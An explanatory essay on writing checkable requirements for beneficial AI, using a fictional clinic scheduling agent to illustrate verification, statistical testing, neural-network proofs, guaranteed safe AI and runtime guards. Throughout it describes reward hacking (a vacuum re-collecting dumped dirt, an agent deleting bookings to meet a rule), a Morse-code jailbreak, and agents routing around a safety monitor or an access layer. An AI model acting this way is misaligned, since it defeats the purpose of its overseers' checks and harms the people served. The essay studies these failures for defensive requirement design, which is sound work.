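# Design requirements for beneficial AI and how each could be checked

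## The two lists of requirements and what makes a requirement checkable

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence that reliably does what people want of it and leaves society better off. This aim is very broad, so two groups of researchers broke it down into narrower properties that engineers could work on. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists four: verification, validity, security and control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five: no negative side effects, no reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

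*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) notes that outsiders can impose rules on developers that require or forbid particular designs, so a government or a customer could demand any of the nine. But a demand has little effect unless somebody can find out whether a system meets it. Here, a requirement means a statement of what a system must do or be that someone other than the statement's author can check. The nine are only names so far, so none of them is a requirement yet.

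### Four kinds of assurance

The article by Russell and colleagues first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Its four properties correspond to different ways a system can fall short of what its makers intended, and it includes a plain question for three of them.

In verification, the developer shows that the system meets its specification, the written or formal statement of the behaviour wanted from it ("Did I build the system right?"). A system can meet its whole specification and still lack validity ("Did I build the right system?"), because a wrong or incomplete specification can allow behaviour that nobody wanted. Control is people's power to correct or stop a system once it is operating ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

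The article gives no question for security, the prevention of intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This question is narrower than the definition, because someone can manipulate the system without gaining unauthorised access, for example by sending a misleading message through an ordinary public form.

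The terms have changed slightly since then. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities that Russell and Tegmark helped to plan, uses "validation" for the question "did I build the right system?" and "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. It also broadens "verification" to include any qualitative or quantitative justification that a system meets its specification, not only a proof. This broader sense is more useful for AI systems, because developers can currently prove little about them. Below, "validity" keeps its older meaning.

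### Agents, rewards and a clinic's software

The list by Amodei and colleagues uses some terms from machine learning. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or moving a robot, rather than only answering questions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In a modern agent, a large neural network computes the policy, so programmers did not write the rule down and cannot simply read it.

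A reward function R(s, a) assigns a score to taking action a in state s. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the reward function scores the action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over a run of T steps, training aims to increase the expected total, E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]. Anything the designer cared about but left out of R does not count towards that total. "Objective function" is the wider term for any such target. In an interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei gave the example of a speech recogniser, whose objective might be the share of words it gets right.

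A running example will make the nine properties easier to compare. A clinic uses a language-model agent to maintain its appointment software. The agent reads tickets, which are short requests and fault reports from staff and patients. It edits the code, runs the software's tests, queries the appointment database and deploys changes to the live system. Its developer trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for closed tickets and passing tests. Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for the clinic's goal of getting patients the appointments they need.

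The clinic and its agent are fictional. The requirements drafted for them in later sections, and all the thresholds, are examples of how to write a requirement. The thresholds are not recommended values.

### Five sources of accidents

Amodei and colleagues began with accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They sorted accidents into three kinds, according to where in the making of a system things had gone wrong.

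The designer may have written down the wrong objective, in which case even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. Negative side effects arise when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment, which leaves the agent indifferent to damage it causes along the way. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because the route past it is faster. Reward hacking arises when an easy solution scores well on the objective but defeats its purpose. For example, the same robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, covers the mess up instead of cleaning it.

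Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from an AI system when people can properly judge only a small share of what it does. The right objective may exist but be impractical to consult every time. For example, an office robot could ask everyone whether each stray object belongs to them, but it would interrupt people too often to be useful.

The remaining two problems come from learning and can arise even when the objective is correct, because the system acts on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for the job. Safe exploration means that an agent that learns by trying things should not try disastrous actions, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a system recognises conditions unlike those it was trained in and behaves sensibly in them, as when the office robot is used on a factory floor.

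Distributional shift does not quite fit this last group. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei described the group as harm that a system does while it is not fully trained. That describes exploration well, but distributional shift usually causes harm after training, in conditions that the training did not cover. The difference matters for writing requirements because a developer can record and restrict everything that happens in its own training runs, but not everything that happens where its product is later used.

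### How the lists fit together

Russell and colleagues classified kinds of assurance, meaning the things one might want shown about a system, while Amodei and colleagues classified causes of accidents. A single failure can therefore fall under both lists, so combining them into nine separate categories would count some failures twice.

The link between them is the form that Russell and colleagues give for a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the clinic agent, φ might state that the database processes one booking at a time and that no other program writes to it. The requirement ψ might state that no change the agent deploys puts two patients in one slot. A mathematician could prove this conditional, and things could still go wrong at the clinic in two ways. First, φ may be false, for example because a receptionist's old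 spreadsheet tool also writes to the database. Second, ψ may hold and the result may still be bad, as with a robot vacuum that collects plenty of dirt by dumping it and collecting it again. Russell and colleagues discuss both under validity.

Each of the five accident sources marks a place where such a guarantee gives way.

| Source of accidents | Where the guarantee gives way |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | ψ leaves out something that people care about |
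| Reward hacking | ψ, or the reward standing in for it, describes a proxy that the agent can satisfy cheaply |
| Scalable oversight | ψ is right, but judging whether an action meets it costs too much to do often |
| Unsafe exploration | ψ has to hold during training, while the policy is still changing |
| Distributional shift | φ describes the training conditions, and the deployed system meets different ones |

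The table has no row for security or control. An attacker tries to make φ false or looks for inputs that φ does not cover. Amodei and colleagues set security aside as a related problem, which fits their focus on accidents, since attacks are deliberate. Control matters most when the guarantee has failed and people need to step in.

### The five parts of a checkable requirement

*Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008) quotes IEEE 830, a professional standard for software requirements, which defines a requirement as verifiable if a finite, cost-effective process exists to show that the software meets it. Because the process must be finite and cost-effective, a test that would take a century does not make a requirement checkable.

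NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists words to keep out of requirements, including "safe", "robust", "adequate", "appropriate" and "minimize". Most published statements of AI principles would lose much of their content without these words. NASA also wants every assumption stated, a tolerance on every performance value, and criteria for deciding whether each requirement has been met.

Put together, this advice comes to five parts:

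- the property, meaning what the system must do or avoid
- the conditions under which the property must hold
- the measure, a procedure that turns behaviour into a number or a yes-or-no answer
- the threshold that the measure must reach
- the evidence that counts, including who produces it

The conditions are φ, and the property, measure and threshold together make up ψ. The evidence is not part of the conditional, and drafters easily forget it because a sentence can look complete without it.

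Take "The system shall be robust." It has a property and nothing else, and even the property is vague. Song and colleagues describe robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, which is a fair account of the word and leaves open what the intention was and how broad the range is. Two honest inspectors could examine the clinic agent for a month and reach opposite verdicts. A version with all five parts might run:

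> The agent shall not double-book appointments when handling tickets that staff or patients submit in English through the clinic's own form, including misspelt, incomplete and contradictory tickets. A script shall compare the appointment database before and after each ticket and count the tickets that newly leave two patients in one slot. The rate of such tickets shall be at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. As evidence, a tester independent of the developer shall run the release version on 3,000 tickets drawn at random from the past year and unseen by the developer, using a fresh copy of the database for each ticket. The tester shall find no double bookings.

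An inspector can determine whether this requirement is met, but it covers only one harm, one language and one channel. The clinic would need many more such paragraphs to describe robust software. I think being able to check the requirement is worth the narrower scope, though a developer who knows exactly what the inspector will count can design the software just to meet that count.

> 

The threshold also needs to be justified. NASA suggests asking what the worst result would be if someone doubled or tripled the tolerance. At 40 tickets a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows about one double booking every 25 days, and tripling it allows one about every eight days. A receptionist could handle double bookings at either rate, but neither rate would be acceptable for lost referrals for suspected cancer.

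### Four kinds of evidence

Proof is the strongest evidence, but it applies to the fewest cases. Song and colleagues describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. For the clinic, a developer might prove that the access rules never let the agent write to the billing records, because those rules are short and exact, but nobody can prove much about which code the agent will write.

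A proof can settle some claims that testing cannot. IEEE 830 gives "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as an example of an unverifiable requirement, on the ground that testing it is theoretically impossible. Meyer (2011), in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, objected that finite testing cannot exhaust even a trivial requirement, such as printing back whatever integer the user types in. He supposed that the example was based on Turing's result on the halting problem, that no general method can decide for every program whether it stops. Programmers can still often prove that a particular program stops. A requirement containing "never" can therefore be checked in some cases, if the evidence clause asks for a proof.

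A statistical test instead supports the claim that failures happen no more often than a stated rate over a stated population of cases. Testers don't need to understand how the system works, which makes these tests especially attractive for neural networks. A test can't show whether the system will fail in a particular case, and it provides little evidence about cases outside the population.

In adversarial testing, a tester searches for inputs that make the system fail, rather than sampling inputs at random. The tester sometimes has access only to the system's inputs and outputs, and sometimes also to its internal weights. One such input refutes a claim that the system never fails. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on the tester's skill, time and access. An evidence clause that calls for adversarial testing should therefore specify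 all three, or a few hours of testing by experts could satisfy it.

A safety case combines the other kinds of evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It can address questions that no single test can answer, such as whether clinic staff will notice an alarm. Each step depends on judgement, so two competent reviewers may disagree about a safety case in a way they could not about a proof.

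### How many clean trials a claim needs

Of the four, statistical testing is the one whose price anyone can work out in advance. Suppose the agent fails on any given ticket with probability p, and that the outcomes of different tickets are independent. The chance of n tickets in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

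p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives for small clinical studies. Because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, the bound is very nearly 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation, where a company must set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in its trials. The same arithmetic applies to software. Showing that a failure rate is at most 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. A developer who has watched a system handle 500 tickets without a failure can claim only that its failure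 rate is at most about 1 in 167.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that the system is safe. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs roughly 47,000 trials with no second failure. The tester must also set the test plan beforehand. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 trials has no failures about 5% of the time. A developer who makes twenty such attempts, with trivial changes between them, then has about a 64% chance of at least one clean run to show the inspector. An evidence clause should therefore require the developer to report every attempt.

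### Why the arithmetic flatters the system

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the sample resembles the cases the system will encounter, and both assumptions are hard to guarantee. Russell and colleagues make the same complaint about the bounds of statistical learning theory, which state that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of those results assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption the article calls somewhat unrealistic, and they still require impractically large samples.

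The first difficulty is getting independent trials. At 40 tickets a day the clinic needs 750 days to collect 30,000 real ones, so a tester will be tempted to manufacture them, say by writing 300 templates and filling each with 100 different names and dates. If the agent handles all the variants of a template alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials and supports a bound of 1 in 100. An agent that edits code adds another difficulty because its changes persist, so a careless change made for Monday's ticket can cause a failure on Thursday. Testing each ticket on a fresh copy of the software restores independence, but the test then misses every failure that builds up over time, as the draft requirement above does.

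Representativeness is a worse problem. Manufactured tickets reflect only what the tester thought of, and last year's real tickets date from before the clinic opened a second site or patients began to write their requests with chatbots. Amodei and colleagues point out that most machine-learning systems come with an unwritten contract that guarantees good performance only if test conditions match training conditions, and that this match is difficult to check and rare in practice. The 3/n bound similarly assumes that conditions in deployment match those in the trial.

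Random sampling can also miss a failure that occurs only on rare inputs. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. Although the failure rate was close to one for requests in Morse code, it would have been close to zero for ordinary requests, and a random sample of 30,000 might well have missed the flaw. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance about a property that matters under attack, because the attacker chooses the input.

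The bound also assumes that the clinic's script catches every double booking, which is easy to overlook because it concerns the tester rather than the system. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, tells reviewers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If the script catches only half of all double bookings, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 30,000 clean trials support a claim of 1 in 5,000. The tester can't learn the script's detection rate from a clean run, so they have to plant some double bookings and count how many the script finds.

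## Verification: proving that a system meets a stated property

An operating-system kernel is the core program of a computer, which controls other programs' access to memory and devices. According to Russell and colleagues, the developers of one kernel, seL4, proved mathematically that the complete kernel meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. As long as its assumptions hold, a proof of this kind covers every input, including those no tester would think to try.

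Programmers wrote the kernel line by line, so somebody can state what each line is for and prove that it does it. A neural network's code is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody chose any of them for a particular purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers arrive at this behaviour by experiment, so they lack the understanding that a conventional safety argument needs.

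Verification also needs a precisely stated property, which is often unavailable. For example, nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a cat". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, names such semantic properties and scale as the two main limits of formal verification.

### Local robustness

Researchers have therefore concentrated on properties that they can state without defining the task. The commonest is local robustness. Let f be a classifier, a function that gives each input a label, and let x be one particular input, such as a photograph. The classifier is robust at x within distance ε if

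f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photograph, it is the largest change to the brightness of any pixel in any colour. The definition has the usual form of a guarantee, where φ is the condition that the input lies in a small box around x and ψ is the condition that the label does not change.

Even a small box contains too many inputs to test them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. If each number can rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the box contains 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

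Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" never changes its label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust.

### Bounding a very small network

The simplest way to prove such a property is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. It then applies ReLU to each end of the resulting range.

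Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, but y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The method doesn't rule this out because it keeps only the two ranges, not the fact that both came from the same x.

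If the requirement is that y is at most 1.5, the system meets it, but a computed bound of 2 does not prove this. Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, because the true range always lies inside the computed one. It is also incomplete, meaning that it leaves some true properties unproved, so an inspector should not read "unproved" as "false". Showing that a property is false requires a counterexample, such as x = 1 for the claim that y is at most 0.5.

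Splitting the input range proves the property. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, and y stays below 1.5 in both, so the property holds. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits wherever the bound is too loose, and repeats.

Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits needed. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting. The best current tools pass linear bounds like these through the network and split only where necessary.

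### Why large networks are hard

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which of the two every ReLU does, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods give its exact range. Branch and bound can therefore eventually prove or disprove any such property, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300 ReLUs.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Edoardo Manino's test set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns a classic NP-complete problem into a network verification problem. The original problem is to decide whether some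 choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Manino turns each variable into a network input between 0 and 1. One half of the network computes the formula, and the other half gives a positive output if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. (The function x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this for one input.) A counterexample to the network's property is then a solution to the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every formula quickly.

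The theorem concerns the worst case. It leaves open how hard the networks are that people actually build.

### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Instead of using a classifier f directly, the developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on every noisy copy and outputs the commonest label. This majority vote is a new classifier, g. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the commonest label and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the label of g stays the same within a distance of

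R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind. The idea is that a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and a lopsided vote cannot flip.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling, using the same arithmetic as for clean trials. If the network gives all 1,000 noisy copies the label picked out by an earlier, separate sample, then p_A is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, the certified distance is about 2.75σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the distance is about 4.01σ, which is less than 50% larger for a hundred times the work.

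Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, so it is attractive where exact verification fails. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f, so a clinic or carmaker relying on it has to run f thousands of times for every decision. The certificate can also be wrong, with a probability the developer chooses in advance.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

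VNN-COMP is a yearly contest between verification tools. In each task, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and it has to prove the property or find a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest had 8 teams and 16 sets of tasks in its main track. The 2026 contest had 11 teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 tasks in all.

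The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The networks came from quite different uses:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a small drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a stated region |
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
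| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys ten rules |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 to every pixel |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

The 94% depends on which tasks the participants propose and vote to include, so it doesn't measure how likely a developer's own question is to get an answer. Some proposers leave out tasks that a basic method can already prove, and others design their networks to suit the tools. Certified accuracy is more informative. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran the winning tool on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5% of its images correctly, and the tool could certify 66.0% at ε = 2/255. The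 same design trained for ε = 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5% at that distance. A developer who wants proofs at the larger distance therefore loses almost a third of the correct answers and gets proofs for only about a third of the images.

The contest also gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds, without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982, though Kaulen's tool ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

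Language models are far outside this range. The contest's closest example is the sentence filter in the table, and its proof covers only a small network at the end of the process. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and nobody has proved anything about that step. The guarantee does not apply to a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the least reliable tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Wrong proofs are especially hard to catch, since the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually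 to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, an evidence clause that accepts "the verifier reported success" relies on the verifier being correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from a network's outputs to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three components. A world model, in the role of φ, describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification, in the role of ψ, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

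The case for the proposal begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Rare failures are especially hard to test for. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by observation alone would take around 115,000 years of testing. The weakness of testing is hard to dispute for severe and rare harms, but it matters much less for double bookings at a clinic, where a few thousand trials are enough.

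The proposal needs a world model that covers every effect relevant to safety, and critics doubt that anyone can build one because the world may be too complicated or too chaotic. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, as the proposal acknowledges, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

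They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. That inference seems hasty, because such a system has to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose. Its predictions might also be encoded in weights that no person can read, and the proposal calls for a model that experts can audit.

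Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This is right, and it helps an inspector. But a trial at the real clinic, unlike a proof, can reveal an effect that nobody thought to model.

Someone also has to write the specification. Formalising "never give harmful advice" would take a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult and point to narrower targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens or a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. It is easier to define a collision between cars than to define correct recognition of a pedestrian. (Whether a specification captures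 what people wanted is a question of validity.)

The last premise is that verifiers can handle the systems in question. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proofs about even simple properties of software take a lot of specialist labour, but they expect AI to do much of it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people need not trust the AI system that found the proof.

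Taken together, the premises are strongest where the specification concerns what happens inside a computer and weakest where it concerns people. The proposal's examples range from translating a program into another language to building a medical diagnosis agent. The translation looks like ordinary engineering, since the old program largely defines what the new one must do. The diagnosis agent would need a world model that describes the human body, and building it is a research programme with no clear end.

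### Proofs around a language model

A developer can prove that a system containing a language model has a property without proving anything about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI component with guards, simple conventional programs that block unacceptable actions, and placing little or no trust in the component. Guards for a self-driving car are hard to build because they must detect what is on the road, which usually requires more AI. Guards for a software agent are easier to build because the agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or query a database, and a conventional program can read those exactly.

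Some rules concern a single call, such as "no writing to the billing records", and others concern the order of calls. A useful rule of the second kind for the clinic is that the agent may deploy a version of the software only after successfully running the tests on that version. To enforce it, the guard keeps a list of versions that have passed and blocks deployment of any other.

The proof goes by induction. Before the agent acts, no rule has been broken. If no rule has been broken so far, and the guard allows only actions that keep it that way, then none will have been broken after the next action. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model chooses its actions, so the guarantee holds for a model of any size, even one that an attacker has taken over.

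The guard cannot guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. They judged runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, to be the most mature way of enforcing rules. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences, and they found no system with a formal guarantee for a whole task.

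One study in the review measured how blocking unsafe actions affected task completion by agents handling customer transactions. The monitor stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings they still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to reach the same end. Dantas and colleagues call this effect the verifier tax. The finding needs replication, but the mechanism is plausible, because training that rewards an agent for closing tickets can also reward it for getting around a refusal.

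Letting a language model write the rules is also risky. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. A wrong rule can look well formed, and the guard will then enforce it. Someone who reads the formal language should check each rule, which is easier if the rules are few and short.

### Proofs about code that an AI system writes

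Developers can apply the same division of labour to code. A person states what the program must do, a language model writes the program and a proof that it does this, and a proof checker rejects the pair if the model made a mistake in either.

Verification is well suited to checking that the clinic's calendar never double-books, meaning that no slot ever holds two patients. The proof has to show that the empty calendar has this property and that every operation on the calendar (booking, moving, cancelling) preserves it. The property then holds after any number of operations in any order. The proof therefore covers failures that build up over weeks, which a test on fresh copies of the database misses. A program that refuses all bookings would also pass, so the specification should also require that a request for a free slot succeeds.

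Most AI-written code, however good, has no proof that it meets a stated property. One example is vibecheck, a tool in VNN-COMP 2026 that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, settled 3,108 tasks and does not appear among the tools with wrong answers. That is impressive test evidence, but a verifier is valuable only if it is sound, and nobody has reported a proof that vibecheck is.

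### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

For the clinic, the most useful thing to prove is a limit on what the agent can touch. The developer puts a small program, the access layer, between the agent and the clinic's records. The agent has no database password and sends its requests to the layer on a fixed form that names an operation and a set of records. A table P lists the permitted pairs. The developer proves that, for every request r and every state s the layer can be in,

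if the layer allows r in state s, then (operation of r, records of r) is in P.

Free-text requests would make this much harder to prove, because the layer would first have to work out what each one does. The draft requirement reads:

> The agent, and any program it has edited, shall not write to the clinic's billing or medical records. This shall hold for every request they can send, including those written by an attacker, provided that the access layer is their only route to the records. A proof checker shall accept a complete proof that the layer allows only the operations in its permission table. As evidence, an inspector independent of the developer shall read the table and the formal statement, run the checker on the layer's source code, and confirm that the clinic runs a program built from that code. The inspector shall also spend five days, with full access to the code and the network,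 looking for a route to the records that bypasses the layer, and shall find none.

The words "any program that it has edited" are needed because the appointment software might have its own database password. If so, the agent could change a bill by adding a line to that software and deploying the new version.

The weakest part is the proof's assumption that the layer is the only route to the billing records, which is supported only by five days of searching. An old password in a settings file would give the agent another route. So would a program inside the database that automatically updated a bill whenever an appointment changed, because the agent could then alter the billing records through a request that the layer was right to allow. The clinic can make the assumption easier to check by moving those records to a separate server that accepts connections from very few programs, so that the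 inspector can examine a short list instead of a whole network.

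## Validity: whether the stated property is the right one

A developer can prove that a system meets its specification and still have built something nobody wants. Russell and colleagues give an example from a textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly empties its dirt container and collects the same dirt again. If the room starts with 50 grams of dirt, ordinary cleaning collects 50 grams, while ten rounds of dumping and cleaning collect 500, which is ten times better by the stated measure.

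A specification is valid if meeting it gives people the behaviour they wanted. The vacuum's specification is invalid, but verification cannot reveal this because the robot meets the specification.

Russell and colleagues suggest a requirement about the cleanliness of the floor instead. This is better, but it must also specify when the floor should be clean. If the floor only has to be clean at six in the evening, the robot can dump dirt all day as long as it cleans up by then. Russell and colleagues also note that such errors are very common in software verification, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

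### A false assumption or a wrong demand

When a guarantee of the form "if φ then ψ" fails to prevent harm, the fault is in ψ if the harm would have occurred even with φ true, and in φ otherwise. In the vacuum example the fault was in ψ, because the room was just as the designer expected.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ship's motion set off the devices, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device met its requirement, but the requirement assumed that a parked car moves only when somebody is stealing it. The company could have added an exception for ferries to the requirement ψ, or kept its cars off ferries so that the assumption φ stayed true.

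False assumptions are mainly a problem of distributional shift. A wrong demand can do harm even in exactly the conditions the designer planned for.

### Can anyone check a specification?

Russell and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a specification. A proof that ψ leads to beneficial behaviour requires a formal definition of "beneficial", and there isn't one. Even if someone wrote a definition B and proved that ψ implies B, somebody would still have to ask whether B was the right definition.

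The argument rules out proving that ψ is the right property, but not other kinds of checking. A single behaviour that meets ψ but that people plainly reject shows that ψ is wrong. People don't need a formal definition of a clean floor to reject a robot that empties its container onto the carpet. Developers can also prove narrower facts about a specification, such as that its requirements don't contradict one another.

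Checking a specification is therefore much like adversarial testing, except that people also have to agree on what counts as a counterexample. Everyone rejects the dumped dirt, but a clinic's staff and patients may well disagree about whether the software should give a latecomer's slot to somebody else. The clinic then has to decide which behavior it wants before anyone can check the specification against that decision.

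### Hazard analysis

Engineers have systematic ways of looking for counterexamples before an accident happens. One is Nancy Leveson's systems approach, which starts from the observation that accidents often happen when no part has failed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors on its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them into the software's requirements, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

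Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which the double-booking rule can illustrate. Suppose staff report that two bookings sometimes land in the same slot, and the clinic agent changes the software to delete the later booking whenever this happens. No slot now holds two patients, so the rule is met, but some patients have lost their appointments without knowing it.

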